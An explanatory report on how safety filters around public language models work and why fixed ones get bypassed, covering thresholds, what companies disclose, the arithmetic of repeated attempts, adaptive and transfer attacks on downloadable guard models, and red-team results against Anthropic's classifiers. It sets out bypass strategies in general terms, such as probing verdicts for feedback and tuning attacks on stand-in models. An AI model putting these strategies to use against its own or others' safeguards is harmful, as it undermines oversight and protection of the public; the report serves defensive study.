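# Why fixed safety filters on public language models get bypassed, and whether to keep a private filter behind them

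## Safety filters and what outsiders can see of them

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to what users type. Companies that sell access to these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not want them to help with every request. For example, a model that can repair a hospital's software can often also find a way to break into it. The companies therefore add safety filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Some users look for ways of asking that get harmful help past the filters. A way that works is called a bypass, or jailbreak.

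If a filter stays the same and responds to anyone, a program can send it one variation of a request after another and note which ones get through. One proposed remedy is for the company to add a private filter, hiding its rules, its decisions or its existence from outsiders. Whether this helps depends on what outsiders can already see.

### One request through the system

When a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for weaknesses in a piece of software, four safeguards protect against harm: a filter on the input, the model's own training, a filter on the output, and a later review of stored conversations. OpenAI describes similar safeguards for its own models, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection.

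The input filter checks everything the model reads, which according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* includes memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

"Input filter" is a slight simplification. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, distinguishes filters that act before the model, during its computation and after it, and Anthropic also filters during computation. In Fable 5.1, the version that followed in September, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Traffic the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this second model's output and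 the probe's result together determine whether to block the conversation.

When the filter is triggered, the app shows the user a notice that the model has switched, followed by an answer labelled with the name of the less capable Opus model that wrote it. If users have turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software developers who reach the model through a programming interface get a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The switch to another model happens only if developers set it up.

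If a request gets through the filters, the model may still decline it, because Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This tendency is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than a separate filter. When the model declines, the user sees an ordinary reply saying so. The system doesn't switch to another model, because only a classifier flagging the request triggers that switch.

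The output filter then checks the answer as the model produces it. If the filter flags the answer, it can cut the text off partway, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment. The filter and the model's trained refusals back each other up. Wang and colleagues count a bypass as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model still produces something harmful, so a request that gets past the filter still fails if the model refuses it.

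Offline monitoring starts after the user has the answer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires requests to these models and their answers to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously ruled out storage. Anthropic explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Staff can read a stored conversation only through a controlled route, such as after an automated flag, and the system logs each access.

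The user sees none of this as it happens, and any consequence comes later. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts, after which the company may withdraw access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, however, announced a scheme in which business customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and the flags go to their staff instead of Anthropic's.

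### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

The simplest filter compares text or files with a list of forbidden items. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, alongside classifiers, to detect child sexual abuse material. Lists work well for known files but badly for text whose meaning matters. A list of dangerous words will block a nurse who asks about overdoses and miss a poisoner who rephrases the request to avoid those words.

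A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can respond to wording that no one put on a list. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that small classifiers are fast but limited in handling complex contexts and disguised requests, while large language models used as judges are typically five to ten times slower. A classifier's policy is also stored in its weights, so adding a rule requires retraining. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (a set of rules that separates permitted from blocked content), built new training data from it and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

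Guard models are filters that are themselves trained language models or classifiers. Some take a written policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two models of this kind. A developer writes the policy, and the guard model applies it to messages, answers or whole chats. Help Net Security points out that the developer can then change the rules quickly, without retraining anything.

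Guard models don't always follow the policy they are given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and ran the guard models again. All of the conversations were now permissible, but DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply written policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. These are small models, and the paper promotes a competing design, but the results are a reason not to treat a filter's written policy as a description of its behaviour.

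All three kinds can be static. A filter is static if its rules, weights and threshold do not change between attempts. (Wang and colleagues use the word differently, for a filter that inspects a request without altering it.) A guard model that could take a new policy every hour is still static if nobody edits the policy. Whether a filter is static also depends on how fast the updates come compared with the attempts. Fable 5's biology filter changed in August, but an attacker who sent a thousand requests on one afternoon in July would presumably have met the same filter every time.

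### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most trained filters compute a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator sets a threshold. In the notation of Kuamr and colleagues, a filter gives an answer *y* the risk score *S(y)*. It passes the answer to the user if *S(y)* ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is the threshold, and withholds it otherwise.

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that it blocks. Missed harm is a harmful request that the filter lets through, and its rate is the share of all harmful requests that get through. The invented counts below show how three settings of the same filter handle 10,000 requests, 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless.

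| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 198 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 3 | 990 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 25 more harmful requests and blocks 178 more harmless ones, or about seven for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches only 12 more and blocks another 792, or 66 for each. At that setting, the filter blocks more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one, even though it correctly allows 90% of harmless requests. This happens because harmful requests are rare, as they are on any service with ordinary customers.

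Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such filters, hypothesize that any reduction in missed harm must reduce usefulness or convenience. This follows almost by arithmetic when only a given filter's threshold changes, but it is too strong as a claim about all filters, because a better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other. Anthropic reports that its retrained biology filter cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% while still generally triggering on harmful and dual-use research content (content that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes). "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the announcement gives no figure for missed harm, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gain came from a better filter and how much from a looser one.

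Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. It calls this band the "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for a wide margin. Fewer harmful requests slip through by mistake, and a user who deliberately gets slightly past the filter reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic judged that this was true of the bypass that led to the model's suspension in June 2026.

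At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. An average over all users understates the effect on people whose work is close to what the safeguards are meant to block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

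### What a company can publish and what it can withhold

A company can choose separately whether to disclose the existence of a filter, its written policy, its workings, its verdicts, and the timing of any consequence for the user. For example, Anthropic has published the policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter at length but kept most of the filter's workings private.

The classifiers were public knowledge from launch, when the announcement named the areas they cover. Anthropic later published the policy, which sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

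| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts); writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
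| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

A security professional can learn a good deal from this about what to expect, but it does not settle every case. One limit shifts whenever rival models improve, because Anthropic aims to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models could not find. The policy also changes between versions. Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for flaws but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be looking because they often lack the source code.

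Anthropic has published an outline of how its filter works. The System Card describes the two-stage design and says that the training data began with harmful exchanges, to which Anthropic added variants that mimic likely bypasses, as well as attacks generated by automated testers. The weights, the training examples and the score at which the filter blocks remain private, so outsiders know that the safety margin is wide but not where it ends. Some other inputs are also private. For a related model, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions work on "account trust signals" without listing them, which suggests that the same request may be treated differently depending on the account.

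The verdict is the filter's decision on one request or answer. Fable 5 shows it to the person affected, through a notice in the app or a refusal category in the programming interface. Developers can also hide the verdict. Willison writes that one Fable 5 safeguard, aimed at requests about developing advanced AI models, originally limited the model's help without telling the user, until an outcry led Anthropic to make it visible. The verdict matters most to someone testing a filter by trial and error, because each visible block or pass reveals a little about where the threshold lies, even when the threshold is secret.

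Timing is the easiest of the five to overlook. A block that arrives within seconds shows the user which request caused it. If a company reviews stored conversations and closes the account two weeks later, the user may have sent several hundred requests by then and cannot tell which of them led to the closure. The company can disclose that it does these reviews while keeping their timing secret.

A private layer is an additional filter that a company keeps at least partly secret by withholding its existence, its rules, its workings or its verdicts. Read literally, this definition covers almost any commercial filter, because a company can publish its policy and still keep the filter's weights and threshold secret, as Anthropic does. The disputed cases are filters whose verdicts or existence the company also hides.

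### Company services and open weights

All of this applies only when the request passes through the company's own computers. The filter is separate from the model. Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to vetted users with some of the safeguards relaxed. The two products differ in the safeguards around the model, which customers of the public version cannot remove.

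The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. Whoever runs the model can leave out an external filter by not installing it. The trained refusals come with the download because they are part of the weights, but the user can retrain those too. The developer cannot add a private filter afterwards, because the requests never reach its servers.

Guard models can also have open weights. OpenAI released both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, which helps small companies that could not build their own filter. But an attacker can run an identical copy, read its scores directly and test it for as long as they like without any company noticing. A business that uses such a guard can still keep its policy text and threshold private. A company that hosts an open-weights model can filter whatever passes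 through its servers, although a customer who objects to the filter can run the same model elsewhere.

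## How automated trials find the gaps in a fixed filter

An outsider can get past a filter without knowing how it works. From the outside, the filter is a function *f* that takes a request *x* and returns either "block" or "pass". The attacker wants a harmful *x* for which *f(x)* is "pass". A program can search for one by submitting different requests and recording each verdict until something passes or the money runs out. Every automated attack on a filter uses some version of this loop, though some programs choose the next request more cleverly than others.

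### Why repetition favours the attacker

An attacker needs only one harmful request to get past the filter, so the operator has to block every such request in every wording.

Each verdict also gives the attacker information, and a more surprising verdict gives more. If the attacker thought a block and a pass equally likely, the verdict carries one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry on average. If the attacker was already 99.9% sure of a block, a block carries about 0.0014 bits and a pass about ten. Most failed attempts therefore reveal very little. A filter that also showed its score would reveal much more with each attempt.

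With a static filter, what an attacker learns about the boundary between "block" and "pass" stays true. A request that passed yesterday will pass again today, apart from any randomness in a guard model's output. If the filter changed every night, the attacker would have to keep checking how much of that knowledge was still true.

A prompt that gets past the filter is also easy to share because it is text. The person who found it can post it, and people with no skill or budget can paste it in.

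### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, *p* is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger filter.

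| Share of attempts blocked | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of success, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Cutting *p* to a tenth therefore means ten times as many attempts. That would discourage someone typing by hand, but a program may only need to run overnight.

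The attempts can come from many people. If 1,000 people make ten attempts each against the 99.9% filter, each person has about a 1% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9%, and the others can then copy what worked.

The same formula explains why an operator's own tests can miss a gap. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure deliberately, rather than at random, may find it much sooner.

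The formula does not depend on whether the filter stays the same. If attempts are independent, the attacker learns nothing from past failures, and replacing the filter every night with another that has the same *p* would not delay the first bypass. A fixed filter is worse for the operator because attackers can learn from its verdicts and reuse whatever passes.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Real attempts are not independent. Variations on one idea tend to fail together, because whatever triggered the filter in one is usually present in the rest. Suppose an attacker has ten techniques, one that passes 1% of the time and nine that never pass. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and uses it for all 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of success. Spreading the attempts evenly over all ten techniques brings the chance back to about 63%. The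 simple formula overestimates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps trying the same thing.

Feedback has the opposite effect, because it raises *p* as the search goes on. A combination lock with four wheels has 10,000 settings, and someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need to try them all. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. A bare "block" is closer to the silent lock, while a score, a refusal category or the point at which an output filter cuts off an answer is more like a click. If an attacker learned enough from the first 200 attempts to raise *p* from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be about 96% instead of 39%.

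Attempts also cost money and attract notice. At *p* = 0.1%, the first pass takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the operator also has a 1% chance of closing the account after each attempt, the chance of a pass before closure is only about 9% per account. An attacker who can open seven or eight accounts, though, has roughly even odds of getting at least one pass.

A request that passes the filter may still not produce a harmful answer, because the model may refuse, the output filter may block the answer, or the answer may be wrong. If one pass in ten leads to something usable, the effective *p* drops to 0.01%, and 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one usable answer. The attacker also gets worse feedback. A program can immediately record that a request passed, but someone who needs a model's help to do something dangerous may be unable to tell a correct answer from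 a plausible mistake.

All these numbers are invented, and outsiders rarely know *p* for a commercial filter. The arithmetic shows only that a high block rate per attempt is weak protection when attempts take little effort and nobody limits their number.

### What researchers learned from spam

Researchers studied this problem in email long before anyone put a filter around a language model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, dates the field's first seminal work to 2004. Many later papers wrongly place its start in 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool image-recognition networks.

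*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players. The filter's operator loses something with each error, and loses much more by blocking a real email than by letting spam through. The spammer gains when a message passes but loses something with each change made to disguise it, since a heavily altered advertisement sells less. A rational spammer therefore disguises a message only when the gain from passing exceeds the loss from the changes. In the main experiments, the spammer gained 20 for a pass and lost 1 for each edit, so the spammer would make up to 20 edits.

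The test set contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account, and it missed 93. In another scenario, which left the spammer fewer ways to disguise a message, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

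The recovery looks better than it should because the improved filter moved last, against a simulated spammer that had tuned its disguises to the old filter and did not expect a new one. Both players also knew each other's costs, and the spammer knew the filter in full, which Dalvi and colleagues call unlikely in practice. When they ran the game for many rounds, it did not always settle, and in one scenario the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Retraining made the spammer's favourite edits useless, the spammer dropped them, and the next retraining made them useful again.

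Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker can only send messages and see which ones it blocks, as a spammer could with a test account. They asked how many messages such an attacker needs.

Their answer covers linear classifiers, a common type of spam filter at the time. A linear classifier describes a message by *n* features *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, such as whether a certain word is present. It gives each feature a weight *w*ᵢ and blocks the message if the weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ is greater than a threshold *T*. The attacker has an ideal message in mind, and each change from it adds a penalty. The attacker tries to find a message that passes the filter with a total penalty close to the lowest of any message that passes.

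Lowd and Meek proved two results about this problem:

- If the features are continuous numbers and the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the attacker can come as close to the lowest cost as desired, within a factor of 1 + ε for any positive ε.
- If the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, the attacker can find a passing message that costs at most twice the minimum.

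In both cases, the number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the description of the filter and the starting messages. This growth is manageable, whereas trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no features would take 2ⁿ queries.

The theorems assume that the attacker knows what the features are, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. They also assume that the filter gives consistent verdicts and does not change during the attack. Lowd and Meek left noisy filters and frequently retrained ones as open questions, and asked whether knowledge that defeats a filter now would still be useful later.

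They also proved that for yes-or-no features, working out whether a particular feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Fully understanding a filter can therefore be much harder than evading it. An attacker may not need the filter's weights to get past it, even if the operator keeps them secret.

Some filters are harder to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that blocks everything except two specific messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. Such a filter would be useless for email, but it shows that whether a few queries are enough depends on the filter and on how the attacker ranks possible messages.

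Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could use only easily guessed words. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and the longest took about 6.5 million. More than half of the searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. These figures exclude the runs that never got started, 16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other.

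Hundreds of thousands of queries is far more than the 3,000 in the arithmetic above, but the two numbers measure different things. The spammer in this experiment already had a message that passed, an ordinary legitimate email, and used the queries to find one that passed and was still nearly as good as the original advertisement. A spammer willing to accept a less effective message could have stopped earlier. Lowd and Meek also designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

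The theorems show that an attacker who sees only verdicts can sometimes do almost as well as one who sees everything. They prove nothing about guard models, because guard models are not linear and nobody can list their features in advance.

### White-box and black-box access

Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and "black-box" if the attacker can only use it. Carlini and colleagues point out that black-box access varies. The system may limit the number of queries, and it may return a probability or only the final decision. Some black-box attackers also know the training data.

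Biggio and Roli argue that even an attack with the least access is not truly "zero-knowledge", because anyone who attacks a malware detector knows that it detects malware and has some idea of what such detectors look for. Similarly, anyone who attacks a filter on dangerous biology questions knows its purpose and has some idea of what it blocks, even if the company has published nothing about it.

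Interpreting a test result requires knowing what access the attacker had. A filter that holds up against a white-box attacker should also hold up against a black-box one, but the reverse does not follow. It also requires knowing whether the attack was adaptive, meaning designed or tuned against the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. An existing attack may fail because the defence interferes with the attacker's tool, even though the gap the tool would have found is still there.

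### Guard models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads a guard model has white-box access to it. They can test it in private, read its scores, and use its weights to compute how a change in the input would move the score. This access removes most of the limits that weakened the simple arithmetic.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures what such access can do and proposes a new filter, LADE, which relies on the protected model's own safety training. Before a model writes the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, it computes a probability for every token it could begin with. These probabilities tend to differ between harmful and harmless requests, even for tokens the model is unlikely to choose. LADE compares 500 of them with the pattern for a stored set of harmful requests and blocks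 the request if they are close enough.

Lee and colleagues tested LADE and four downloadable guard models, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the protected model. In the standard attack, a program tries only to make the model answer a harmful prompt. In the adaptive attack, the program also tries to get a "pass" from the filter, using full details of how the filter works. The adaptive attack was run on 50 harmful prompts and could try 128 candidates in each of 200 rounds, or 25,600 per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each filter still classified as harmful.

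| Filter | Caught under the standard attack | Caught under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| LADE | 100% | 48% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99.7% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 91.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 61.3% | 0% |

A filter's score against the standard attack is almost no help in predicting how it will do in the next test. Llama Guard 3 had a perfect score against the standard attack, then caught one prompt out of 50 in the next test.

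LADE did best, with 24 out of 50. Lee and colleagues think this is because LADE reads the same probabilities that the protected model uses to begin its answer. The attacker has to change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. A guard model is a separate program, so the attacker can work more independently on getting past it and on getting the protected model to comply. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between the filters as the cause.

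These scores should be read with some caution. Three of the standard-attack scores can't come from 50 prompts (91.7% would be 45.85 prompts), and they match scores from another test in the same paper, so the two columns may be based on different prompts. The sample is also so small that a filter catching 6% of such attacks would score zero out of 50 about one time in twenty. The scores count only the filters' verdicts, not how often the protected model went on to give a harmful answer or how often that answer was useful.

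The biggest limitation is that Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of adaptive attack, and their follow-up shows that the choice of attack matters a lot. They collected prompts from a different attack that had evaded LADE and added them to its stored examples. On similar prompts that LADE had not stored, its detection rate rose from 42% to 93.5%, while the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. The improved version's score then fell from 96% to 48% under a stronger adaptive attack. The original LADE scored 24% against this attack, half its score in the table.

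A score under an adaptive attack is therefore an upper limit on how well a filter resists attacks, because somebody may find a better one. The scores of zero are more informative, since a better attack can't lower them. In this set-up, 25,600 private trials per prompt were enough to bring these guard models' scores to zero.

### Old prompts and new ones

Some attackers don't need to tune anything, because a guard model may fail on harmful requests unlike those in its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, which developers may have used in training, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but it judged only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared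 with 91.0% of the public ones.

Young reports a drop for every model, but part of it comes from how he put the two sets together. According to his breakdown by category, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A filter that passes nearly everything gets a respectable score on the public set just by passing the harmless prompts. His other figures allow an estimate of the results for harmful prompts only.

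| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's performance still drops sharply by this count. Llama Guard 3 no longer shows a drop, because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Google's ShieldGemma-9B shows nearly the same pattern.

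Young suspects that Qwen3Guard's result arose because it learned the public prompts, or their style, during training, but he says he can't prove this. He also acknowledges that the new prompts may lean towards styles he expected to work, and he gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for them. Many of the new prompts contain no openly harmful wording, so some of the misses may reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful rather than a gap the developer would want to close.

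Young tried each prompt once and used no program that learned from the verdicts, so his result is closer to a measurement of *p* than to a search. For Qwen3Guard and prompts of this kind, *p* was about two in three, so an attacker would usually get through on the first try. The 99.9% block rates used in the arithmetic may be realistic for requests that resemble the training data but far too high for others.

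Two of the guard models, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. They did so in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases respectively, according to an automated count that Young checked only in part. If the operator's software treats anything other than a clear "unsafe" as a pass, these prompts get through the filter.

### When an attack transfers

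An attack developed on one system transfers if it also works on another. Because of transfer, downloadable guard models matter even to companies that never use them. An attacker can do the long search in private, on a stand-in, and send only the results to the real target. Biggio and Roli describe this approach for attackers who can't inspect the target. The attacker may train the stand-in on similar data or use the target's verdicts to make the stand-in behave more like it, which is a way of copying a hidden filter. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the spammer similarly learned a simple model of each new filter from that filter's verdicts.

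An attack transfers better when the two systems have more in common. In Biggio and Roli's account, the attacker ideally has data from the same source as the target's training data and knows which features the target uses and what type of learning method produced it. Their evidence comes from spam, malware and image classifiers, so it can't show how often attacks transfer between guard models.

In Young's results, at least seven of the ten guard models misjudged each of 291 prompts. If the models had made their mistakes independently, at the error rates that Young reports for harmful prompts, there would have been only about 140 such prompts. Guard models from different companies thus seem to share some weaknesses, perhaps because they learned from similar examples. But these shared mistakes on ready-made prompts do not show that an attack tuned to one model would work on others, since it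 may exploit quirks that no other model has.

The LADE paper also has indirect evidence, from a defence rather than an attack. Lee and colleagues learned the warning pattern on one model and used it to protect another. Average accuracy across all 36 pairings of six models was 96.6%, so safety training seems to leave similar traces in models from different developers. But when they left out the steps that match up the models' different ways of dividing text into tokens, the average fell to 89.3%, and some pairings involving Llama 2 dropped to about 40%. This suggests that what two systems share may be of little use to someone who doesn't know how each represents its input.

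A guard model's verdict can also depend on the operator's threshold and instructions. A request that scores 0.6 would pass an attacker's downloaded copy with a threshold of 0.7, but a company running the same model with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Young tried seven versions of the instructions on five of the models. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Keeping the instructions private would probably make an attacker's copy of ShieldGemma-2B a worse guide to the real filter. It may make little difference for Qwen3Guard, although individual verdicts can change even when average accuracy is stable.

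Transfer can be useful even when it is unreliable. Suppose that only 5% of the attacks that work on the stand-in also work on the target. If the attacker prepares 60 different ones and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works on the target is about 95%. Reaching the same probability by direct trials at *p* = 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests, giving the operator many more chances to notice the attack.

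## How long deployed filters have held

Attackers can't download the filters that protect Claude or ChatGPT, so they have to test every attack through the company's own service. Researchers have tested these filters with paid volunteers, government experts and automated attackers. In some tests the filter held for thousands of hours, and in others it failed within ten minutes.

Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Most testers looked for a universal bypass, a technique that works for most or all harmful requests in a field. Others counted every harmful answer. The results also depend on what the testers knew, how long they worked, and whether they tuned their attacks to the filter they were testing.

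### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal bypasses because an attacker without training would need correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row and couldn't spot a wrong one. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of *N* steps, so the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Real steps are not independent, though, and a partial answer is sometimes enough.

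Training starts from a written constitution, the same kind of document that Anthropic later rewrote for Fable 5's biology filter. The constitution lists harmful and harmless categories of request. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Programs then translate and reword these examples and combine them with known bypasses, and a language model generates more attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless conversations and trains language models on the whole collection to act as classifiers.

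After every token, the output filter produces a score that estimates *p*(harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given the tokens so far. The system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the filter on this running maximum. Because that can make training unstable at the start, they began with the separate scores and completed the switch three-quarters of the way through.

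To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They knew the system's general design and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist of key facts as the average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more, whereas a real attacker without expertise would not get this feedback.

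Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, but none contained answers to more than five at full detail. One report looked like a universal bypass until Anthropic traced the result to a fault in its own installation of the filter. Up to 128 tokens could still reach the user after the output filter had flagged an answer.

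The prototype did this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. Anthropic also paid participants only $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour, with nothing extra for getting more than half the detail in an answer.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards, to find out how much each one contributed.

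| Safeguards in place | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both filters | 0.5% |

The filters clearly did more than the trained refusals. But five out of six prompts failed even against a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filter that the answers were no longer what they needed. Getting past a filter can therefore make the answer less useful to the attacker, much as a spammer's disguises weaken the advertisement.

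A second version of the filters needed little enough computing to be practical. Anthropic expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built both filters from a smaller model. Of 5,681 automated attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the protected model refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the same model with only its trained refusals. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

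The 95% comes from a much easier test than the bounty programme. The attempts used methods absent from the filters' training data, and some targeted filtered systems in general, but no attacker adjusted them in response to these filters' outputs. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds partly using their own collection of bypass attempts, which may have raised the figure slightly. The long human test was run on one filter, and the low refusal rate was measured on another.

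Anthropic also put a later version of the system online for about a week in February 2025 and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal bypass. The finding that thousands of hours of testing produced no universal bypass therefore holds only for the earlier prototype, not for the design in general.

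### Hours of expert work

By December 2025, when it published its first review of trends, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a successful universal bypass for every system it had tested. It counts a universal bypass as successful if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI stress-tests safeguards in partnership with the companies that build them, which can give its staff access that ordinary attackers lack.

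The time needed to find a bypass has increased, however. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a bypass for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers of safeguards at several companies, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repairs once somebody finds a bypass.

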